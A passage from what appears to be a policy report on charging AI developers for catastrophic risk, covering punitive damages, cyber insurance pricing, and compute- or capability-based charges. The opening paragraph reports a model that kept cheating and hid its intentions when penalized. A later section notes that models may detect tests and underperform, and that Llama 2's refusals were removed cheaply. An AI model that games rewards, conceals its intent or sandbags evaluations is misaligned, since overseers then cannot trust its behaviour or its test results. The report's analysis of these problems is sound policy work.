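Hochberg's result comes from a simple mathematical model, and the paper notes that the OpenAI incident doesn't show that training caused any concealment. But in an earlier experiment, a model penalized for detected cheating kept cheating and stopped revealing its intentions. Hochberg finds two remedies that don't always favor concealment. One is to remove the benefit of cheating whether or not anyone notices it, for example by repairing the flaw it exploits. The other is to reward the model for reporting that a task can't be solved. The paper also recommends checking the model with an independent monitor that played no part in its training, and reporting incidents, fixes and the results of these checks to an independent body. Only the independent monitor's alarms should count toward lowering a charge.

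### Weil's punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts, instead of a tax office, should make developers pay for near misses. Weil's near misses do some harm, but little enough for the developer to pay for. If the case shows that the developer also risked a disaster too large for it to pay for, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. US courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. In simplified form,

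punitive damages = expected loss from the unpayable disaster / chance of a near-miss case.

If a model has a 1 in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the expected loss is $10 million. If the chance of a near-miss case is 1 in 100, damages of $1 billion make the developer's average payment equal that expected loss. A large company can afford the full $1 billion. Nobody has to bill developers whose models never cause trouble, and the court can examine what went wrong before it sets the amount.

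Trout, who designed the government insurance program that surveys experts, argues that fees set in advance would make better use of developers' private information. Trout also expects such fees to make it clearer to developers which risks to reduce. A developer can see this year's fee and ask what would lower it, but can only guess what a future jury will decide.

Weil's formula also depends on the uncertain probability used to set a charge. If the jury thinks the risk of disaster was 1 in 100,000, the damages rise to $10 billion. If near-miss cases are rarer, with a chance of 1 in 10,000, even the original estimate of the risk gives damages of $100 billion, which many developers couldn't pay. A disaster may also happen without a near miss first. If the yearly chance of a case is 1 in 100, a developer has about a 90 percent chance of paying nothing for ten years.

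## How insurers price cyber risk

A court can make a developer pay for a near miss only after it happens, whereas an insurer collects a premium every year and loses money if the premium is too low. Cyber insurance is the closest existing market to insurance for AI risk. Pain (2023), writing for the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, lists several difficulties in insuring cyber risk. Three of them also apply to AI: a lack of useful loss history, risks that people create, and complex links between victims.

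### What goes into a premium

An insurer starts with the expected loss and adds a surcharge in case its estimate is wrong. It also needs capital to pay claims in a bad year, and the shareholders who provide it want a return. Expenses and profit usually take a fixed share of the premium, so

premium = (expected loss + uncertainty surcharge + cost of capital) / (1 − share for expenses and profit).

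Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. It holds enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, the standard in EU law, and pays shareholders 10 percent a year on that capital. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 10 claims a year and must be able to pay 19.

Now suppose a tenth of the risk comes from a flaw in software that many customers use. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that attackers exploit the flaw and hit 100 customers at once. The insurer still expects 10 claims a year on average, but it has to prepare for a year with about 109.

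| | Independent losses | Partly shared losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | $9 million | $99 million |
| Expected loss per customer | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Uncertainty surcharge, 20% of expected loss | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of capital per customer | $900 | $9,900 |
| Expenses and profit, 30% of the premium | $5,529 | $9,386 |
| Premium | $18,429 | $31,286 |

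The shared flaw raises the premium by 70 percent without changing the expected loss. A regulator that based charges on premiums would therefore have to find out how much of each premium pays for capital.

The insurer would not see this in its past results. With the shared flaw, it pays out an average of 29 percent of its premiums in 99 years out of 100, which makes its prices look far too high. In the remaining year, it pays out almost 350 percent.

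### Where early cyber prices came from

US states require many insurers to file their policies and pricing methods. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. In 56 of them, the insurer explained its prices.

Many insurers admitted that they had no reliable data. They used published surveys, their underwriters' judgment, competitors' prices and rates for other kinds of insurance. One based its loss trend on ten years of claims against people who manage money for others, because that insurance had similar limits. Slides titled *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* paraphrase some of the insurers' explanations as "We're guessing" and "We're using someone else's guess." If insurers copy one another, similar premiums may not be independent estimates of the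 risk.

The simplest method in the filings gave every customer the same price. One insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20 percent and the cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It reserved 35 percent of the premium for other costs and profit, so each customer paid $99.60 / 0.65, or $153.

Of the 69 pricing schedules, 19 used flat rates, a few with adjustments for broad hazard groups. The other 50 adjusted a base rate, and 39 of those took the customer's security into account. In one example, the base rate was $5,000 for a company with up to $100 million in assets and $45,000 for one with nearly $100 billion. Raising the limit from $1 million to $10 million multiplied the premium by about 4.8. In other examples, insurers multiplied the premium by 0.85 to 1.20 depending on the industry, and by 0.80 to 1.20 depending on whether the customer had an up-to-date security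 policy.

An insurer using all these tables would charge a healthcare company with $200 million in assets about $32,000 for $10 million of cover if the company gave the best answers about its security policy, and $48,000 if it gave the worst. Other security questions could widen that gap. But a developer whose safeguards removed 90 percent of its risk would need a much larger discount than schedules like these usually allow.

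The security questionnaires had a median of 26 questions. They focused on how much sensitive data a company held and asked little about its technology. They usually asked whether a company had a security policy but not what it required, and only one questionnaire asked about the security budget.

### Scans, claims data and discounts

How thoroughly insurers assess security has varied over time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) describes hands-on assessments at first, then light questionnaires when insurers competed hard to cover data breaches. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, insurers began asking more questions again, and many now scan customers' systems from outside. Coalition, a cyber insurer, builds its catastrophe model from data it continuously collects on policyholders. It argues that using substitutes like location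 and revenue instead can distort loss estimates.

Insurers can scan for a company's unpatched servers that face the internet, but they have to ask the company whether its backups work. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that underwriting is more sophisticated than it was a decade ago but still relies on what customers report about themselves. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a customer's policy after a ransomware attack. The customer had stated that it used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but according to Travelers it had not protected its servers that way.

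Insurers have some evidence about which controls deserve a discount. In 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Companies that reported hardening their systems, for instance by switching off unneeded services, were less than a fifth as likely as others to suffer a successful attack. Multifactor authentication was associated with a smaller reduction, about 30 percent, and only when companies used it for all their sensitive systems. These are correlations based on self-reported answers, and companies that adopt such controls may also differ in other ways. No insurer appears to have tested a control by requiring it of randomly chosen customers and comparing their claims with those of other customers.

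An effective control may bring only a small discount. If a control prevented 30 percent of the separate attacks in the earlier example but none of the shared ones, the premium would fall by about 15 percent, because the insurer would need nearly as much capital as before.

### NotPetya and the price swings

In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware spread to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Insured losses exceeded $3 billion, much of it under property policies that neither clearly included nor excluded cyberattacks. Insurers had priced those policies for risks such as fires and storms. According to Insurance Portal's *Non affirmative coverage a growing regulatory concern*, supervisors still consider such "silent" cover a critical problem.

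The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay, citing war exclusions. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the remaining insurers later settled. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies starting in March 2023. After such a change, the premium can stay the same even though the customer bears more of the risk.

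Ransomware caused the next shock. Nearly half of the policies that Romanosky and colleagues studied had excluded extortion or ransom, but insurers that covered them lost heavily. By the last quarter of 2021, US cyber insurance prices were rising 130 percent a year, according to Marsh.

Cyber insurance prices have since fallen while claims have risen. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) cites figures from US state insurance regulators showing that claims rose 20 percent in 2025 and insurers' losses rose from 48.7 to 53 percent of premiums. Prices fell in early 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* reports that the price of cyber reinsurance, which insurers buy to protect themselves, fell 32 percent at the January 2026 renewals, largely because the supply of capital exceeded demand.

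Warnings about AI had not reversed the trend by October. In *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, Sellers (2026) found that the JPMorgan chief's concerns about Anthropic's Mythos had not yet affected cyber insurance prices.

Insurers may have charged too much in 2021, and customers have improved their security since then. Hinton also cites data from the insurer Chubb showing that the average claim by small and midsize companies fell from $215,000 to $142,000, although the average for the largest companies doubled to $4.4 million. Cheaper insurance therefore doesn't prove that insurers are ignoring a danger. But a charge linked to cyber insurance prices would have fallen for two years, partly because investors had money to spare, even as claims rose.

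### Three models, three catastrophes

For the rare events that would hit many customers at once, insurers rely on commercial catastrophe models. In *Behind the Firewall* (2025), the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ran three leading models on the same estimate of the global cyber market, which collected $16.6 billion in premiums in 2024. The results, in billions of dollars of insured losses, were:

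| Chance per year of a loss at least this large | CyberCube | Cyence | Moody's | Highest divided by lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 50 | 24.9 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 200 | 45.6 | 24.1 | 20.1 | 2.3 |

The chance of a loss of about $24 billion is at least 1 in 50 in CyberCube's model but 1 in 200 in Cyence's. A charge proportional to that probability would be at least four times as high under CyberCube's model.

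Cyber risk models differ mainly in their estimates of how many companies one event would hit, and partly in their estimates of how often such events would happen. The estimates are fairly close for data theft, which has many precedents, and furthest apart for failures of cloud services. Guy Carpenter says the estimates differ because there has never been a catastrophic cyber loss, so modelers have to rely on expert judgment.

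Further work on the models has not brought their loss estimates closer together. The first comparison of the models, RMS (2019), covered 46 US companies and found no consensus on extreme losses. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) tested updated models on 50,000 policies and found that their loss estimates were not necessarily converging. In those updates, Cyence removed some of its most severe events to keep the extremes plausible, while CyberCube increased the number of companies hit in its largest scenarios.

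Years without a major cyber event are weak evidence about how likely one is, as with AI catastrophes, although a product director at Cyence's owner argues that each such year is informative. The chance of going ten years without a $24 billion loss is 82 percent if the yearly risk of one is 1 in 50, and 95 percent if it is 1 in 200.

The effect on premiums is smaller than the table suggests. If insurers held enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss, using the highest model instead of the lowest would require another $25.5 billion. If that capital costs 10 percent a year, it adds about $2.6 billion a year, or 15 percent of premiums. AI forecasters disagree far more than these modelers do. Policy limits also cap the losses in the cyber models, whereas a charge on catastrophic AI risk has to include losses that no policy would cover.

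### AI insurance in late 2026

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk rather than price it. Since January 2026, they have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage.

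The exclusions were still spreading in November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most policies do not mention AI. Insurers were in the same position before NotPetya, when they covered a risk they had not charged for.

Specialists are selling some of the missing cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers insurance for AI agents alongside AIUC-1, an audit standard for areas such as security, safety, reliability and data protection. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, has sold guarantees of AI systems' performance since 2018. These products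 mostly cover businesses against ordinary failures, such as a leak of customer data or a costly wrong answer, so their prices are very little help in estimating catastrophic risk.

Frontier developers can buy only limited cover. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.003 percent of a $10 trillion loss. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

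The reinsurer Swiss Re considers extreme accumulations of cyber losses too large for private capital by definition (Hinton, 2026, in *Swiss Re*). Investors could in principle take on more of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a specified disaster happens. But cyber makes up only about 1.4 percent of a $63 billion market for such securities, which *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) attributes to the difficulty of modeling cyber risk.

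### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Two of AIUC's co-founders and Trout, who proposed the government insurance program for AI, make this case in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They cite Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building practices. All three have a financial interest, since the co-founders sell AI insurance and Trout consults for their company. One co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, also sits on the board of METR, whose evaluations could influence what insurers charge.

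Cyber insurance provides some support for their argument. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with helping to make multifactor authentication standard. FDD reports that security chiefs use insurers' questions to persuade their boards to approve stronger protection.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that these tools will make AI safe, because they have done little for cybersecurity. FDD agrees that underwriting has not changed companies' security as much as policymakers expected.

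Insurers often don't find out what went wrong in a cyberattack. A 2023 study by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers often discourage breach investigators from writing detailed reports, because plaintiffs might obtain them. Without those reports, an insurer may know what an attack cost but not which precaution would have stopped it. Competition also makes it harder for insurers to demand better security, since a customer that dislikes the demands can switch to an insurer that asks for less.

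The skeptics are more convincing about catastrophic risk. Insurers helped spread multifactor authentication after learning from many claims how attackers got in. They have no claims from AI catastrophes to learn from, and by the time they did, the damage might be irreversible. The optimists may well be right about frequent harms, such as data leaks by AI agents, and preventing those could also remove some of the steps toward a catastrophe.

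### What a charge can take from a premium

A premium is an outside estimate of risk backed by the insurer's money, but it only reflects losses up to the policy limit. Suppose two developers each have $300 million of cover and a 1 percent chance per year of causing a loss above that. The first developer's loss would be $1 billion, while the second's would be $1 billion in 99 cases out of 100 and $10 trillion in the other. The insurer expects to pay $3 million a year for either developer, so it has no reason to charge them different premiums. The full expected loss is $10 million a year for the first developer and about $1 billion a year for the second.

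The premium also depends on what courts would make the developer pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) warns that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless they are liable for them. If victims had a 25 percent chance of winning in court, an insurer would expect to pay about a quarter of what it would if they were certain to win, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

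Premiums can still help estimate how often losses reach the limit. Companies often buy large amounts of cover in layers from different insurers. Suppose an insurer charges $200,000 a year for a layer that pays the part of a loss between $250 million and $300 million, and half of that price covers expected losses. The expected payout is $100,000 a year on a $50 million layer, which implies a chance of about 1 in 500 per year that a covered loss goes that high.

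After checking the exclusions and the legal rules, a regulator could compare that figure with the developer's own estimate. It would still need a separate estimate of the losses above the limit. A 1 in 500 chance of such losses each year would justify an annual charge of $10 million if they averaged $5 billion, or $2 billion if they averaged $1 trillion.

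## Charging on compute or capability instead of estimated risk

A regulator that relies on insurance premiums must still estimate the losses above the policy limit, where most of the catastrophic risk lies. A government could avoid estimating each model's risk by charging on a proxy it can measure directly, such as the computation used in training. A good proxy is easy to verify, hard to manipulate and closely tied to the risk, but no candidate does well on all three.

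### The fee for nuclear plants

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US government promised to cover part of the damage from a nuclear accident and charged plant operators a fee in return. The fee was $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, so a reactor with 3 million kilowatts owed $90,000 a year. Officials could read the capacity from the license, and operators could not understate it.

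Under this fixed rate, which Trout criticizes, an operator that improved its cooling system or trained its staff better still owed $90,000. The company could have lowered the fee only by choosing a smaller reactor when it designed the plant.

A reactor's power output is a rough guide to how much damage an accident could do, because a larger reactor contains more radioactive material. But it does not measure the probability of an accident, which is the part that operators can change. The fee therefore did not reward safety, but this mattered less than it would for AI developers, because nuclear operators also had to satisfy safety inspectors and AI developers have no comparable inspectors.

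### Compute thresholds and how to count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute usually produces a more capable model, and three laws use it to decide which models need extra attention:

| Law | Threshold, in operations | Training after the original run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Counts, but an outside company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute |
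| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Counts |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Counts |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the EU rules. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* give the text of the state laws. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The National Law Review reports that the July amendments to the AI Act did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models.

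Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved.

For 50,000 chips that run for 100 days at 40 percent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, this gives about 1.7 × 10²⁶. The second method, which suits language models that use all their parameters for every token, is

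operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 28 trillion tokens also comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. If the two methods give different totals, an auditor can tell that one of the inputs is probably wrong.

The Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30 percent. At a charge of $500 million per 10²⁶ operations, that error would change an $850 million bill by up to $255 million. But estimates of catastrophic risk can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

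The guidelines also specify which computation counts. A developer that generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Computation for safety tests and failed experiments doesn't count. This exclusion avoids discouraging tests, but it also gives developers a reason to relabel training as research.

Verification is easiest when a developer rents its chips. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) notes that large cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether it goes to training or to running models. When a developer owns its chips, an auditor can use electricity bills to set an upper limit on the compute used. For example, 50,000 chips that each need 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, use 168 million kilowatt-hours in 100 days of training. However, the bill doesn't show whether the chips were training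 a model or answering customers' questions.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check the records against the declared training run. Sammet and Wale propose a simpler version, in which operators would have to keep chip logs for at least a year and would face heavy penalties for disabling the logging. California officials must consider how easily outsiders can verify a definition when they recommend changes to SB 53's thresholds each year.

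### How compute and danger come apart

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about an eighth as many in two years. It would be just as capable, but it would fall below California's threshold and owe about an eighth of the charge.

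Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, creates a bigger gap. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and 2 × 10²⁵ to distill most of its abilities into a small one. The European guidelines don't count the large model's training toward the small model's total. At $500 million per 10²⁶ operations, the developer would owe $2.5 billion for the large model and $100 million for the small one. But adding the large model's compute to each small model's bill would make a developer with ten distilled models pay for the same training run eleven times.

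According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's law covered models distilled from frontier models at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The definition in the amended law has no such clause.

Later training can also change a model's danger out of proportion to the compute it uses. A company that adds 30 percent to a model's training compute stays below the European one-third limit, even if the extra training gives the model dangerous skills. Removing a model's refusals can take far less compute. Researchers did it to Llama 2 for under $200.

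Finally, a model can do better if it spends more computation on each answer. *AI Cap-and-Trade* estimates that a company with OpenAI's traffic uses about 10²⁷ operations a year to answer questions, roughly as many as the largest training runs use. A charge on training alone would encourage developers to train smaller models and let them work longer on each problem. Charging for the computation used to answer questions as well would remove that incentive, but most of the added charges would be for harmless questions.

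### Effective compute

Effective compute corrects for better algorithms. Trout, who wants fees to depend on it, defines it as

effective compute = operations × algorithmic efficiency.

If algorithms are eight times as efficient as in a base year, a run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 8 × 10²⁶. A developer then does not lower its charge by using a better algorithm to train an equally dangerous model with less computation.

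A government agency would have to estimate the efficiency factor. Trout suggests the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Epoch AI's 95 percent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. That implies efficiency rises by a factor of 3.3 to 28 over two years, so the charge for the same training run could vary more than eightfold.

A single factor for the whole industry would also undercharge the developer with the best secret methods. To set a separate factor for each developer, the agency would have to measure how capable the developer's models are and compare that with the compute the developer used. Once it had measured capability, the agency could charge on that directly.

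### Capability scores

Tests of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what makes a model risky. A regulator could charge according to how well a model plans a cyberattack or troubleshoots work with viruses. But AI's expert-level score on the written virology test poorly predicted how much AI helped novices in a laboratory. These tests also measure what a model can do without safeguards, so a charge based on them would not fall when a developer added safeguards.

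General measures of capability draw on more data. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty))),

where s is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The index can rank models that took different tests, but its scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by giving one model 130 points and another 150, a difference of 15 percent. If it had subtracted 100 from both, the ranking would be the same, but a charge proportional to the index would be 67 percent higher for the second model. To turn points into dollars, the government would still have to estimate how much risk each point adds.

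METR uses a more natural unit, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the charge were $10 million per hour of time horizon, the developer of a model with a 27-hour horizon would owe $270 million. If horizons kept growing tenfold a year, the charge for its successor a year later would be $2.7 billion, although the measurement doesn't show that the successor would be ten times as dangerous.

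METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tests on coding and optimization, so it has fewer useful human comparisons. Longer tasks also take more human work to calibrate. Having three people complete each of 100 27-hour tasks would take 8,100 hours, or about four years of one person's work. With too few long tasks, the results become imprecise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

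Ordinary tests have a related problem, called saturation. Once most models score near the top, a charge based on the score barely distinguishes between them, even if one is much more capable. When researchers released GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in 2023, GPT-4 answered 39 percent correctly. By late 2025, the best models scored above 90 percent on its most widely used subset.

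Developers usually want high test scores, but they would want low ones if a high score raised their charge. A developer could tailor a model to do badly on the test, or put little effort into finding out what it can do. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, even if no one at the company intended it. Similarly, US regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

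Faivre and Cen warn that if good benchmark results lower a tax, firms may pass the test while barely changing the underlying risk. Regulators can make this harder by keeping some tests secret, replacing them often, and testing the version customers use. They should also let independent experts try to bring out a model's full abilities. Each step makes capability scores more expensive to produce and less routine.

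### Data, tokens and revenue

In its simplest form, Sammet and Wale's data tax multiplies the number of parameters by the size of the training dataset. This is close to a tax on compute, since compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens. The main difference is that a developer can train on the same data repeatedly without paying more. One model in the European Commission's examples was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

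It is also unclear which data to count. Sammet and Wale set their rate so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion. Those figures describe GPT-3, but OpenAI filtered the 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes before training it. If the tax counted only the filtered text, the bill would be about $13 million.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which would charge for use through a percentage surcharge on the tokens that an AI company bills to final customers. They want it to address unemployment and lost tax revenue, not catastrophe. Companies could underreport tokens, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways and customers can't see all of a model's reasoning. Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check the counts, with standard rates for each type of model as a fallback. They acknowledge that neither method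 works reliably yet, so for now auditors would need access to the models' inner workings. A company that runs an open model on its own computers could avoid the tax altogether.

Revenue is the easiest measure to verify because auditors already check it, but it is the least informative about danger. A developer that gives away a powerful model would owe almost nothing, even though users can remove the model's safeguards.

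| Charge base | Ease of verification | Link to catastrophic risk | What it discourages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Good | Moderate, and weakening | Large training runs |
| Effective compute | Fair | Moderate | Large runs and more efficient algorithms |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Fair, with expert testers | Strong for inherent risk | Dangerous skills, but also thorough testing |
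| General capability scores | Fair, and getting harder | Moderate | Useful skills |
| Data | Poor | Weak | Large datasets, including data for safety training |
| Tokens | Fair for sales, poor for private use | Weak | Use, whether harmful or not |
| Revenue | Good | Very weak | Sales |

These ratings are judgments, not measurements. Training compute is probably the best starting point, because its link to risk has well-known weaknesses and auditors can check it to within tens of percent. But like most of the other bases, it doesn't reward developers for safeguards.

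### Same compute, different safeguards

For example, two hypothetical developers each use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model with an inherent risk of 1 in 10,000 per year of causing a $10 trillion loss. Developer A's safeguards leave 8 percent of that risk in place, and Developer B's leave 60 percent.

| Per year | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss with safeguards | $80 million | $600 million |
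| Cost of safeguards | $50 million | $5 million |
| Charge on compute, at $500 million per 10²⁶ | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Safeguards plus compute charge | $1.05 billion | $1.005 billion |
| Charge on residual risk | $80 million | $600 million |
| Safeguards plus risk charge | $130 million | $605 million |

Under the compute charge, B is $45 million better off than A. A could save the same amount by switching to B's safeguards, but the switch would add $520 million a year in expected loss. Under the charge on residual risk, A is $475 million better off than B, so B has a strong reason to improve its safeguards.

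That holds only if the risk estimates are right. If B persuades the regulator that its safeguards also let through only 8 percent, it pays $80 million, the same as A. B cannot misstate its compute by nearly as much.

### A default charge with verified reductions

A government could combine the two by charging on compute unless a developer can show that its risk is lower:

- without a verified estimate, the developer pays the default charge on compute;
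- with a verified estimate, it pays the estimated expected loss or a floor, whichever is higher.

If the floor is 10 percent of the default, A pays $100 million instead of $1 billion once its estimate passes. An honest B pays $600 million. As with the floor on banks' capital, this limits how much any developer can gain from a wrong estimate.

The scheme puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under an ordinary risk charge, a regulator that rejects a developer's estimate has to find another, and METR's reviews of Anthropic did not provide one. Under a default charge, the developer pays the default until its evidence is adequate, so missing tests or withheld records cost it money.

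The EU already uses a similar rule to classify models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the most advanced capabilities, but the developer may argue that it doesn't. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold and end only when the Commission accepts the developer's arguments and notifies it. A charge could work the same way, with the developer paying the default amount while it waits for a decision.

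The default also automatically penalizes false claims. If B claims the same protection as A and the regulator believes it, B pays the $100 million floor. If the regulator rejects the claim, B pays $1 billion instead of the $600 million it would have paid by being honest. Lying saves B money on average only if the regulator accepts false claims more than 44 percent of the time. If B had to pay only the correct $600 million after a rejected claim, it would lose nothing by lying unless there was a separate fine.

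Honest developers also risk being overcharged. If the regulator wrongly rejected one good estimate in five, A's average bill would be $280 million instead of $100 million. Developers therefore need a quick appeal and partial reductions in the charge for the parts of an estimate that pass review.

The default charge must be high enough to make proving a lower risk worthwhile. If it were $90 million and an audit cost $10 million, A would gain nothing by proving that its expected loss is $80 million. Setting the rate also requires an estimate of risk, but only for the industry as a whole, not for each model. Faivre and Cen expect AI firms to lobby for narrow tax bases and generous exemptions, and some firms may move their training abroad.

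A developer will not submit an estimate higher than its default charge, so the developer of a distilled model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would owe only the default $100 million even if the model's expected loss was $600 million. The regulator therefore needs the power to charge more when it has evidence of unusual danger, much as the European Commission can designate models below its compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The regulator also needs lower thresholds for specialized models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models but at 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

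The hardest problem is deciding which estimates to accept. If reviewers accept the usual methods and those methods miss the same danger at every developer, all developers will get a reduction they haven't earned. If reviewers are as strict as METR was about Anthropic's August report, perhaps no developer will get one. They would then all pay based on compute alone, and the charge would reward safeguards no more than the nuclear fee did.
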